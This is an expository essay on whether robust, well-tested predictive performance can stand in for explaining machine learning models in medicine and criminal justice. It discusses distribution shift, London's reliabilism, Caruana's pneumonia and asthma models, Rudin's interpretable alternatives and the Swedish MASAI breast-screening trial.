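# Whether robust predictive performance can substitute for explaining machine learning models in high-stakes settings

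## What it would mean for robustness to replace explanation

A predictive model is a rule, usually fitted by a computer to past records, that takes in facts about a case and returns a guess about something nobody yet knows, such as whether a patient with pneumonia will die or whether a borrower will repay. Hospitals, lenders and courts use such models in high-stakes settings, where someone can lose their life, health, liberty or livelihood because of a wrong prediction. Many of these models are black boxes. Rudin, Barnett and colleagues, computer scientists at Duke University, use that term for any formula that is too complicated for a human to understand or that its owner keeps secret.

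People disagree about what evidence they need before relying on a black box. Some accept the substitution claim, that explanation is unnecessary if a model's performance is robust enough, meaning that its predictions stay good when conditions change. Others first want an account of how the model works. A fair amount of the disagreement arises because "robust" and "explanation" each have several meanings, and people shift between them.

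### How developers train and test a model

A developer starts with records that each pair some inputs x (age, blood pressure, the pixels of an X-ray) with a known outcome y (died or survived). A loss function assigns a number to each prediction. In the simplest version, a wrong prediction gets 1 and a right one gets 0. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until the average loss on the records is low.

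That average flatters the model, because a flexible enough one can simply memorise its training records. So the developer keeps some records back and scores the finished model on those. The usual procedure, as Lipton (2016) describes it in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, is to split the records at random, so that the training and test cases come from the same distribution. (A distribution is the set of probabilities with which each combination of inputs and outcomes turns up.)

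Testing a model on a random split of the data shows only how well it will do on more cases of the same kind. In-distribution data come from the same source as the training data, and out-of-distribution data come from a different one. A test on held-back records from one hospital is an in-distribution test however many records there are. Advocates of pure prediction have always been open about this limit. The statistician Leo Breiman, who in 2001 urged colleagues to judge models by how well they predict, wrote that the theory's one assumption is that the cases are independent draws from a single unknown distribution (quoted in Mayo's *The AI/ML Wars*, 2022). Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, allows that accuracy might be all anyone needs for cases similar to the data, but the difficulty is with cases that differ from them.

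### Three ways the data can change

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use. Statisticians distinguish three kinds.

The first kind of shift, covariate shift, changes the distribution of the inputs, P(x), but not the probability of the outcome given the inputs, P(y|x). Suppose a hospital builds a model from its pneumonia patients, who are mostly over seventy, and a university clinic whose patients are mostly about twenty adopts it. The risk for a person of a given age and blood pressure may be the same in both places, but the model was trained on very few young patients.

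In label shift, the frequency of the outcome, P(y), changes, but the distribution of features among the sick and among the healthy, P(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a model flags 90% of scans that contain a tumour and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. In a specialist clinic where 10 patients in 100 have a tumour, half of its flags are correct. If the same model screens the general public, where 1 person in 100 has a tumour, it reads each scan as before, but only about one flag in twelve is correct.

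Concept shift is a change in P(y|x), the relationship between input and outcome. Lipton's example is a model, described by Rich Caruana and colleagues, that assigned pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. Asthmatics did die less often in the hospital's records, because doctors treated them more aggressively. Using the model to decide who gets urgent care would cause concept shift, because asthmatics would lose the treatment that had lowered their risk.

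Real changes of setting usually mix all three, but they are worth separating because the remedies differ. More varied records help with the first. A clinic that knows its own tumour rate can correct for the second with arithmetic. For the third, records from before the change cannot show what happens after it, however many there are.

### What "robust" has to mean

Robust performance is an error rate that stays low across a stated set of shifts. The standard way to make that exact is to take the worst case:

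R(f, U) = sup over Q in U of E_Q[loss(f(x), y)]

Here f is the model, U is a specified set of distributions, and Q is any one of them. E_Q is the average loss when cases come from Q, and "sup" (supremum) is the highest of these averages, or the limit they approach if none is highest. Suppose a model errs on 4% of patients at one hospital, 6% at a second and 15% at a third. Its mean error across the three is a little over 8%, but R is 15%.

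The 15% ceiling also holds for a mixture of patients from those three hospitals in any proportions, because the average loss on a mixture is the weighted average of the losses at each hospital. The guarantee does not cover a fourth hospital with different patients or practices. If the error there is 30%, adding that hospital to U doubles R, even though the model has not changed.

Calling a model "robust" means nothing unless U is specified. If U contains only the training distribution, R is the ordinary expected error that a held-back test estimates. If U contains every conceivable distribution, every model fails completely, because one can always imagine a world where the right answer is the opposite of the model's. A claim such as "wrong on at most 6% of patients at each of these forty hospitals" is meaningful because it specifies U, and people can check it.

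Two hospitals can differ in many ways, from the brand of scanner to the order in which nurses fill in a form. Which of these differences U should cover depends on which inputs the model relies on. If the model relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the answer in the training data but has no stable link to it elsewhere, the difference that matters may be one no doctor would think to list. A tester can sample many places and trust that the sample includes the dangerous differences, or can look inside the model to find out which differences are dangerous. Much of the disagreement over whether robustness can replace explanation is about how well the first method works without the second.

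### Three kinds of explanation

An inherently interpretable model is simple or constrained enough for a person to follow its calculation directly. Doctors have for years used one for pneumonia, the CURB-65 score, which gives a patient one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and an age of 65 or more. A higher total means a higher risk of death. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) presents hand-computed scores like this as the classic medical example, but acknowledges that they may lack accuracy on complex data.

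Models that look simple are not always readable, though. Lipton points out that a linear formula with many inputs, or a very deep decision tree, can be harder to understand than a compact neural network. Even a weight that is easy to read may mislead. For example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

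A post-hoc explanation is an account of a black-box model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. It might be a heat map over an X-ray marking the regions that most affected the diagnosis, or a list of feature weights. LIME, a widely used tool, varies the inputs of a single case many times, records how the output changes, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP, another such tool, divides credit for the prediction among the inputs. With both, the black box still makes the decision, and the user gets an approximate explanation of it.

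*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) proposes measuring how much the approximation loses by building a second predictor from the explanations alone and checking how far its accuracy falls below the black box's. The gap was small on the datasets in that study, which gives post-hoc methods some limited support. But the second predictor only adds up separate effects, so an explanation that reveals an interaction, such as two drugs that are dangerous only together, doesn't score any higher for it. The measure also doesn't capture whether a clinician could follow the explanation.

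A mechanistic explanation describes the internal computation that produces a model's behaviour. The clearest examples come from toy models. Researchers who analysed a small network that had learned clock arithmetic (where 9 + 5 = 2) found that it represented each number as an angle and added numbers by combining rotations. To check this explanation, they removed the components involved, and the network's accuracy collapsed. An explanation like this supports predictions about how altering the model will change its behaviour, which a heat map generally does not. No one has produced an explanation this complete for a large medical model.

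Human experts mostly offer post-hoc explanations. Lipton notes that people may reach a decision by one process and explain it by another. A hospital that demands a mechanistic account of how software reaches its decisions is asking for more than its consultants have ever provided. Whether it should demand this depends on what the explanation is for.

### Four jobs

Lipton examined what people want when they ask for interpretability and found that their answers were diverse and sometimes in conflict. The answers shared a concern that test-set performance, which developers optimise, doesn't match the real-world consequences of mistakes. The usual scores are calculated only from predictions and true answers, so anyone who also asks for an explanation presumably wants something that these leave out. Four such wants matter most in high-stakes settings.

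Explanation can help find faults in a model. Rudin and Barnett, for example, ask whether a model often predicts the right answer for the wrong reason. The asthma rule is the standard case. Researchers found it because one of the models trained on those records was a set of readable rules. In a passage quoted by Nautilus, Caruana and colleagues wrote that neural networks trained on the same data had surely picked up the same pattern, but that it would have been hard to spot there. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) treats interpreting a model as another way to test it, on the condition that some of what one interpretation finds holds up under others.

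*Helping a user decide when to overrule the model.* A doctor deciding about one patient needs more than an error rate measured over thousands. Lipton observes that users may care about which cases a model gets right as well as how many. Suppose two models each misread 5 scans in 100. One fails on unclear scans that a radiologist would also misread, so handing over control doesn't increase errors on average. The other fails on scans that any radiologist would read easily, so a human should keep watch over it. An explanation is supposed to help the doctor notice which kind of case she has. Whether it does so depends on people as much as on models. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites earlier work in which explanations did not reliably improve performance, and calls for trials with human users to settle the question.

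*Giving reasons to the person affected.* Glenn Rodriguez was denied parole because of a miscalculated score from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. In her slides *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?*, Rudin notes that staff enter 137 factors by hand for each person. If they get 1% of entries wrong, the chance of at least one error on a form is 1 − 0.99^137, or about 75%. Rodriguez could not have learned which entry to dispute from the tool's accuracy over the whole prison population. Lipton similarly argues that for the European Union's right to explanation to be useful, an explanation has to make claims that could turn out false and give the person some way to contest them.

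A model can predict accurately without showing what would happen if someone intervened. Lipton notes that a borrower can raise a credit score by asking for a higher credit limit and spending no more than before. This does not make the borrower any more able to repay. Post-hoc methods can show what the model would output if an input were different. Working out what would then happen in the world requires causal knowledge, and inspecting the model yields at most a hypothesis that somebody still has to test by experiment.

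### A strong claim and a weak one

The claim that robustness can replace explanation has a strong and a weak version. The strong version is that a model with a low R(f, U), for a sensible U, needs no explanation for any of the four jobs, so a single job that robustness cannot do would refute it. The weak version is that robustness can replace explanation for at least one of them.

The strong claim is most attractive to people who equate trust with confidence that a model will perform well. Lipton says that, on that definition, a sufficiently accurate model is trustworthy and interpretability serves no purpose. Defenders of the claim can also answer many objections by enlarging U. If U includes the distribution that would result if triage sent asthmatics home, R reveals the failure without anyone reading the model. But only someone who had already thought of asthma would know to include that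 distribution. No choice of U seems to help with the third job, since R is a fact about populations and the person refused parole is asking about one decision. A defender would have to say that a good record is reason enough, or that nobody owes that person a reason.

Few writers argue that robustness can fully replace explanation. The philosopher Alex John London prioritizes demonstrated reliability over explanation in medicine. Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), denies that one must usually give up accuracy to get a model people can understand.

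### The 2017 debate

In December 2017, the two sides publicly debated whether machine learning needs interpretability at all. The debate was part of a symposium at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. The organisers were not neutral. In their abstract, *Interpretable Machine Learning*, they had said that plain black-box models would not suffice for self-driving cars, because engineers need ways to understand the cars' rare but serious mistakes.

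The NIPS entry for the debate (2017) lists three speakers: Yann LeCun, then director of AI research at Facebook, Patrice Simard and Rich Caruana. *NIPS 2017* (2017), a fuller list of the conference's sessions by the GitHub user hindupuravinash, adds Kilian Weinberger and links to a video. Neither gives the sides that Simard and Weinberger took. LeCun argued the negative, saying that testing matters most in the end and that doctors prescribed aspirin long before anyone knew how it worked. Caruana had warned in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (2017) that black boxes can be dangerous in medicine despite high accuracy. In the debate, he brought up the asthma rule and argued that some flaws in testing show up only when people can read the model. LeCun granted that testers have to be careful. Krakovna (2018), who spoke at the symposium, called the debate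 "somewhat sloppy but entertaining" in *Deep Safety*.

LeCun had made a related case that same week, after the Google researcher Ali Rahimi told the conference that machine learning had become alchemy. Synced's *LeCun vs Rahimi* (2017) reports his reply that engineers have almost always built things that work before theorists understood them. That history is hard to dispute, but as an argument for substitution it bears mainly on the first job, whether testing catches the faults that matter. Aspirin is a poor guide to the third job because it isn't used to make decisions about people, such as whether to grant parole.

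## The argument that tested performance is enough

LeCun mentioned aspirin in passing, and in 2019 Alex John London built a full argument around it, limited to medicine. London argues that careful testing matters more than explanation where people know little about the underlying causes, and that a general rule requiring medical models to be explainable would hurt patients.

### Why medicine differs from bridge-building

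London starts from the premise that medicine itself doesn't meet the standard people set when they want a medical program to justify its advice. Structural engineers can meet that standard because they know enough about materials and loads to calculate a bridge's stresses before it is built, so they can explain why it will stand and which parts of the design are negotiable. Doctors, however, prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. In 2019, after half a century of using lithium to stabilise mood, nobody was sure why it worked.

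Medical theories are also often wrong. Drugs enter development because somebody has a theory about why they should work, but roughly nine in ten never win approval for any use, and half of the drugs that reach phase III, the large trials that precede approval, fail there. In one trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those people were getting lung cancer and dying at a higher rate than the comparison group.

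A plausible theory can do more harm than no theory, because it makes a trial look unnecessary. Surgeons long favoured radical mastectomy on the theory that removing more tissue made the cancer less likely to return. Another theory, about how cancer drugs act, led doctors to give women with end-stage breast cancer very high doses of chemotherapy followed by a transplant of their own bone marrow. Doctors learned that both theories were false only through trials.

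London adds that doctors' judgement is also a black box. Patients in a clinic differ from trial participants, so doctors adjust for age, sex or other illnesses in ways they may be unable to explain, and an equally qualified colleague might adjust differently. A hospital that rejects a model for being opaque may instead be relying on judgement that is just as opaque and that nobody has tested.

A less accurate diagnostic tool misses disease or sends healthy people for needless tests, so London thinks anyone who prefers one for its simplicity owes patients a justification. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, quote London's claim that a blanket preference for simpler models "is simply a lethal prejudice". The claim applies only where nobody has concrete assurance that patients will gain something to offset the lost accuracy.

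The aspirin and mastectomy examples make a better case for testing than against reading models, because they concern theories of the body. A readable model is a calculation, and a reader can be right about what it calculates even if everyone is wrong about the disease. For example, anyone can see that the CURB-65 score adds a point for confusion without knowing why confused patients die more often. So the poor record of medical theory doesn't show that inspecting a model is unreliable.

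London replies that readers will infer more from a model than how it calculates its predictions. One model of hospital readmission linked a negative cocaine test to a higher chance of readmission. Doctors can't learn from this association how to keep patients well, but they may think they can if they see it. This worry about how readers interpret the model is fair, but a clear warning might address it as well as hiding the association would.

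### What London requires of a tested model

Regulators approve drugs for particular conditions, and London wants models to be treated the same way. Each model should come with a list of the decisions it has been validated for, and regulators should discourage other uses. During development, testers should use several datasets that reflect the variety of real clinics to find where the model stops being accurate. Before a hospital relies on the model, a prospective trial, which enrols patients and then follows them, should compare it with standard care on outcomes that matter to patients. If doctors already do the same task, the trial should measure their accuracy too. The hospital should then keep auditing the model, because clinical practice changes.

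London asks developers to find and state the U in R(f, U), which requires far more than a good score on held-out records. Trials of roughly this kind exist, such as Sweden's MASAI trial of AI in breast screening, but London's argument doesn't support a hospital's decision to buy a model based on test-set accuracy alone.

### The pneumonia models

Both sides cite the same case, a model that predicted a lower risk of death for patients with asthma. In the mid-1990s, a multi-institution project compared machine learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The plan was to admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients, because outpatient care is cheaper and safer for low-risk patients than a hospital stay.

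The project scored its models by AUC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one dataset, neural networks reached 0.86. Logistic regression, a formula that gives each input a weight and adds up the results, reached 0.77. The team still chose logistic regression over the networks. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) gives the reasons.

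According to Caruana, the asthma rule came from another program in the comparison, which produced readable rules. The team took it to the doctors, who consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. The doctors said the pattern was probably real. Asthmatics received aggressive treatment, usually in intensive care, and probably sought help sooner because they watch their breathing.

Logistic regression had learned the same thing, but the team could find its weight on asthma and change it from negative to positive. They could also have repaired the neural network, for example by retraining it without asthmatics, but they couldn't tell what else it had learned. Their example was pregnancy. If doctors also treat pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk and recommended sending them home.

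Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to one of the datasets with a newer kind of readable model. It held 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (10.86%) had died, and 46 facts about each. They trained on 9,847 patients and tested on the other 4,352. The model has the form

log(p / (1 − p)) = b + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_jk(x_j, x_k)

Here p is the patient's probability of death and b is a baseline. Each f_j is a curve that turns one fact, such as age, into a number of points, and each f_jk does the same for a pair of facts. The model used 46 single terms and 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. A person can plot each term in the model and see what it adds. A patient whose points total −2.2 has a risk of about 10%. A fever above 41.5°C adds a point or more, and one extra point raises that patient's risk to about 23%.

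This model scored 0.858. Random forests and LogitBoost, two black-box methods that combine many decision trees, scored 0.846 and 0.849, and logistic regression scored 0.843. The comparison doesn't include the 1990s neural network, but the network had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on this dataset, which puts it roughly level with the readable model.

The asthma pattern appeared again, along with others that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death. The curve for heart rate had a strange shape, which led the researchers to discover that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. Somebody had entered zero for the 91% of patients whose rate was normal or unmeasured.

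### Two readings of the asthma rule

London argues that the network correctly gave asthmatics a low risk, because it was meant to predict deaths under standard care. Every patient's outcome in those records depended on their treatment, and asthmatics are just the patients for whom this was easy to notice. On this reading, the mistake was using a model that predicts outcomes under existing care to decide who gets that care.

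Caruana agrees with much of this, and the dispute is about what would have protected the asthmatics. An insurer setting prices would want the asthma pattern left in, and a hospital deciding whom to admit would want it out, so whether the model is correct depends on its use. In a later talk, *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) points out that a model scores better on the test set if it learns such patterns.

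London's safeguard is to use models only for decisions they have been validated for. This answer is better than it may first appear, because even someone who knew nothing about asthma could have seen from the study plan that deaths under existing care don't show who would be safe without that care. Under London's rule, no pneumonia model, readable or not, was ready to be used for sending patients home until a trial had tested it for that purpose.

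But the project was preparing for a clinical trial, and the team feared that the network would harm patients during it. London's conditions give little guidance on how to protect the first patients in a trial from such a fault. Testing on records from more hospitals wouldn't have helped. If doctors everywhere sent asthmatics to intensive care, every hospital's records would have shown the same pattern.

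A trial might not have caught the problem either, if it reported only the average. Suppose each arm has 4,000 patients, of whom about 430 would ordinarily die, and 200 have asthma. If the model's advice doubles deaths among the asthmatics from 16 to 32, total deaths rise to about 446, but chance alone moves a total of that size by about 20 in either direction. A trial that counted asthmatics separately would probably expose the harm, and doctors already worried about asthma might well have asked for that. It is less likely that anyone would have asked for a separate count of patients with a history of chest pain.

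London also suggests that with fuller records of treatment, even a simple program would have learned that asthma is dangerous without intensive care. But it could have learned this only if the records included enough asthmatics who had gone without that care. The more consistently doctors gave asthmatics the intensive care they needed, the fewer such cases the records would contain.

Caruana's argument also has a gap, because reading the model revealed a suspicious pattern but not the risk to an untreated asthmatic. The doctors' explanation about intensive care is very plausible, but London warns about plausible medical explanations. For chest pain and chronic lung disease, Caruana and colleagues only suspect the same cause. Anyone who redraws a curve by hand has to guess how far to move it. That guess can't be checked on the test set, because the old records favour the unrepaired model,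 and a correct repair might well lower the score.

Caruana warns that deleting the asthma variable before training is not enough, presumably because wheezing and other related facts would carry some of the same information. The case therefore supports both reading the model before anyone is exposed to it and running a trial to check the repair. Neither step could probably have replaced the other.

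### Computational reliabilism

London argues mainly from the history of medicine. Durán and Jongsma's *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021) reaches a similar position from the theory of knowledge. It draws on reliabilism, the view that people are justified in trusting a model if they have evidence that it is usually right, even if nobody knows why. People trusted thermometers on this basis long before they had a good theory of heat.

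Their version, computational reliabilism, comes from earlier work on computer simulations by Durán and Nico Formanek. Its formal definition compares two probabilities. The next results from a reliable system are more likely to be trustworthy than the next results from an unreliable system that happened to do well once by luck. Their example is a program that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff may believe that a given dose is right because the program that produced it is reliable, and four things can show that it is:

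- Verification and validation. Verification checks the program's answers against known solutions, and validation checks them against experimental data.
- Robustness analysis, which asks whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact of some simplification in it.
- A history of successful and unsuccessful implementations.
- Expert knowledge, meaning specialists' assessment of the system and its results.

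Durán and Jongsma also argue against relying on transparency. If a second program explains the first by producing a heat map, we need a reason to believe that the map shows what the first program did. But the second program is opaque too, so it raises the same problem. This is a good objection to post-hoc explanation, but it doesn't apply to inherently interpretable models, such as a score that a nurse can add up herself, because they don't need a second program to explain them.

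It is unclear how far Durán and Jongsma mean to do without transparency. In the same article, they propose transparency as a further indicator of reliability and describe it as "necessary, although not sufficient". If transparency is necessary, reliability can't replace it. Yet in *Response to our reviewers*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) say that their approach doesn't require opening the algorithm and is a genuine alternative to transparency. The later statement fits the rest of their argument better.

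A doctor may have good reason to believe a reliable program's prediction and still not know what to do about it. Suppose the program predicts that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, a dangerous infection. One doctor gives antibiotics at once. Another waits for symptoms, because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both are putting safety first. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between justified belief and justified action in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of the case for reliabilism compelling but still see reasons for fear.

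However, the gap does little to support the case for explaining the model itself. A full account of the program's calculations wouldn't settle whether to treat the baby. The two doctors need to discuss risks and values, and include the baby's parents in that discussion.

### Whether a model is enough like a drug

London argues that if doctors can use lithium without knowing how it works, they can use a well-tested model without knowing how it works either. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, accepts that this argument about double standards deserves serious attention. The US Food and Drug Administration already classes machine learning models as medical devices, in a similar category to ultrasound and X-ray machines. But Grote objects that the results of drug trials and model trials don't generalize equally well.

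When a drug trial includes people from all the relevant groups, researchers often expect the effect to carry over to ordinary clinics. But a model that works at one hospital can fail at another in the same city, probably because a drug acts on bodies, which are much alike from one hospital to the next, whereas a model acts on data, which depend on local cameras, forms and labelling habits. Unlike one trial of lithium, which is evidence about lithium in general, one trial of a model is evidence only about that model with those inputs.

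London can partly answer this objection. His conditions already include varied test data, a search for the limits of safe operation and continuing audits, which would make no sense if one trial settled the matter. Grote also notes that philosophers dispute how far the results of drug trials transfer. The objection therefore weakens the drug analogy as a reason for confidence, but it doesn't defeat London's procedure. A blood test that each laboratory has to calibrate would be a closer comparison than aspirin, and it would suggest more local checking and therefore more expense.

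A different objection to computational reliabilism is that it sets no minimum level of reliability. Grote observes that, under its formal definition, a model could count as reliable just for being slightly better than a poor predecessor. For example, a yes-or-no model that is right 51% of the time would seem to pass if compared with a coin toss, which is right 50% of the time. Grote thinks the four indicators address the right issues but calls the theory a research programme, because nobody has turned them into procedures with required levels of accuracy and robustness.

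Two years before, Durán and Jongsma had answered earlier critics by saying that trust comes in degrees and that their list was open to additions, such as measures of a model's uncertainty. This makes the theory more flexible but doesn't supply a threshold. London's version is better on this point because it requires the model to do better for patients than the care they would otherwise get, which a trial can check.

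Grote also objects that good average performance doesn't establish that a model is right about a particular patient, and that London's approach leaves the clinician with little to do but defer to the model. The point about averages applies to drugs too, but a doctor can watch how a patient responds to a drug and stop it. If a model misses a tumour, there may be no chance to correct the mistake.

### What a readable model costs in accuracy

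The case for black boxes assumes that a hospital must give up some predictive performance to get a model it can understand, but Rudin argues that often it doesn't have to. One of Rudin's examples is COMPAS, the tool used in Glenn Rodriguez's parole decision. As Grote and Buchholz recount in *Shaking up the dogma*, Rudin offers an alternative with three rules that use only age and the number of past crimes, and reports that it predicts reoffending equally well.

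Rudin also argues that readability can raise accuracy over time, because a developer who understands the results can process the data better on the next attempt. A developer would want to know, for example, that the heart-rate column is full of zeros.

The published numbers give Rudin considerable but not complete support. The table shows AUC scores from Caruana and colleagues and from the September 2026 study *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*. An additive model sums one curve per input.

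| Task | Linear or logistic model | Additive model | Additive model with pairs | Black boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.8432 | 0.8542 | 0.8576 | 0.8460 and 0.8493 |
| Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.7523 | 0.7795 | 0.7833 | 0.7671 and 0.7835 |
| Small public datasets, average | 0.883 | 0.900 | not tested | 0.917 |

The readable model with pairs scores highest on pneumonia and only 0.0002 below the best black box on readmission. The readmission task is a serious test, with 195,901 patients in the training data and 3,956 facts about each. But the researchers who ran these comparisons had helped to invent the readable method. Their readable model for readmission also has more than 4,000 terms, which nobody is going to read in full. Caruana and colleagues instead show the six terms that added most to the risk of each of three patients. This helps with an individual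 case, but it checks the whole model much less thoroughly than looking through the 56 terms for pneumonia.

The black boxes did better in the 2026 study. Out of 1,000 pairs, each with one positive and one negative case, the additive model would rank about 100 the wrong way round and the black boxes about 83. The true gap may be larger, because the black boxes' AUC of 0.917 is an average across four types, and a developer would pick the best one for the job. But the study attributes the gap to interactions between inputs, and its additive model had no pair terms, which can partly capture those interactions. The AUC scores also come from yes-or-no tasks on fairly small datasets, with at most 5,404 records. Some of the datasets are medical, but others concern spam and wine quality, so the scores are a poor guide to how much predictive performance a hospital would lose by choosing the additive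 model.

Rudin's claim is harder to apply to images. Grote and Buchholz point out that it is about tabular data, where each column already stands for something, such as age or blood pressure, whereas a single pixel means nothing by itself. One neural network for mammograms addresses this by comparing parts of a new image with typical examples it learned in training, and its accuracy is close to the best. Grote and Buchholz concede that "interpretable" means something different here, because the model is still a deep network and not a simple formula.

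They also say they know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, though people often talk as if there were one. But the numbers don't establish that a good readable model exists for every problem. Rudin advises keeping black boxes out of high-stakes decisions unless no interpretable model can match them. London should have no objection when the two are equally accurate, because the "lethal prejudice" is a preference for less accurate models. Rudin and London disagree only about cases where an accuracy gap remains after a real effort to close it.

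In 2022, Bell and colleagues tested how well people understood models in two policy settings, for instance by asking them to anticipate a model's output. They found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, which supports Rudin's position, but they also found that people understood some black boxes as well as the supposedly interpretable models. Extra information about a model may have confused them. Grote and Buchholz urge caution about such experiments because the participants are typically not experts, have little at stake and have never used the model before. The result still suggests that developers should test whether people can understand a model instead of inferring it from the type of formula.

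### When the less accurate model might help patients more

Hatherley and colleagues accept, for the sake of argument, that readable models are less accurate, but say that some may still do patients more good. A diagnosis helps only if someone acts on it. People tend to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make even a minor mistake, although following it would give better results overall. Experts in the field and people who find the algorithm opaque are especially prone to this.

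A less accurate model could prevent more errors if doctors follow its advice more often. Suppose doctors make 20 errors in every 1,000 cases. A black box's advice would correct 12 of them, but doctors follow it only half the time, so it prevents 6. A readable model's advice would correct 10, and doctors follow it 80% of the time, so it prevents 8.

This objection is strong against choosing models by test-set accuracy but weaker against London, who wants trials that measure what happens to patients. The results of such a trial would already reflect any benefit lost because the black box's advice was ignored. If patients still did better with the black box, Hatherley and colleagues would need another reason to prefer the readable model.

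Hatherley and colleagues have an argument for interpretable models that doesn't depend on clinicians being right to distrust black boxes. If enough doctors refuse to use black boxes, even out of prejudice, designers have reason to build something that doctors will use. But the evidence Hatherley and colleagues cite is about people's reluctance to follow algorithms, and they claim only that interpretable models may produce better outcomes in some cases. Patients may also have different priorities from their doctors. In a study that Hatherley and colleagues mention, members of citizens' juries were less inclined to put interpretability above accuracy in healthcare than in other settings. The argument also doesn't apply if software acts on its own predictions, without a clinician who could ignore them.

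## What trials and operating records can show

London's case for tested models rests on trials, which randomly assign people to the model or to usual practice. Once a model is in use, its operating record also shows what happened when people relied on it. Both can justify some trust in a model that nobody can explain. How much trust they justify depends on how rare the feared failure is and how much the setting changes.

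### The MASAI trial

MASAI, in Sweden, was the first randomised trial of AI in breast screening. It is also the largest trial of AI in any kind of cancer screening, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026). Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers at four sites randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups.

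In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan, as is standard in Europe. In the other group, Transpara, a commercial program, first gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. Two radiologists read the scans that scored 10, and one read the rest. The program also marked suspicious areas on scans that scored 8 or more. Radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to turn on the marks only at the end of their own reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

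The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear scan, either before the next screening round or within two years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The table combines them with the earlier counts from Hernström and colleagues.

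| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer who got a clear result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
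| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with almost the same number of false alarms.

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to show that screening with AI was not worse than screening without it by more than a chosen margin, in this case 20%. The interval cancer rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The method passed because the top of that range is just under 1.20. But the range also includes 1, and chance could easily produce the difference between the raw counts, which were 82 with AI and 93 without. ecancer reports that AI reduces later diagnoses by 12%, while *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by a panel of experts, more carefully calls the fall nonsignificant.

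The rise in sensitivity is less likely to be due to chance but harder to interpret. Random assignment should have made cancer about equally common in the two groups, yet doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer turned up afterwards, so most of the extra cancers probably wouldn't have come to light within two years. Some were presumably dangerous tumours caught early, while others may have been overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the woman.

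The types of cancer found are fairly reassuring on this point. Most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours, and there was no increase in the low-grade, non-invasive kind that doctors most worry about overtreating. But MASAI did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Live Science for *'A second set of eyes'* that the interval cancer rate is "a very good surrogate measure" of those deaths. If she is right, the trial gives good evidence that AI support does not make deaths from breast cancer much more common, but only weak evidence that it prevents any.

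This is still enough for a screening programme to act on. Radiologists are scarce, and the trial showed that a programme much like Sweden's could nearly halve their reading workload without a large increase in missed cancers. Finding this out did not require knowing how Transpara calculates its scores. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, many Swedish regions have begun using AI this way.

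### What MASAI does not isolate

MASAI compared two ways of organising a screening service, and radiologists decided which women to recall in both. Transpara flagged the riskiest 655 scans as "extra high risk", and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. They recalled only 38.9% of them. If all 655 had been recalled, about 400 more women would have come back for tests, on top of the 1,110 who did. The trial is therefore evidence about radiologists who use Transpara, and a hospital can't use it to justify letting Transpara decide alone.

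*Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study of 30,724 stored scans. The study estimated that having radiologists read only the scans an AI program rated as high-risk could cut human reading by about 70%, but would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. This may be a good trade, but the estimate comes from old scans whose readers never saw the program's advice.

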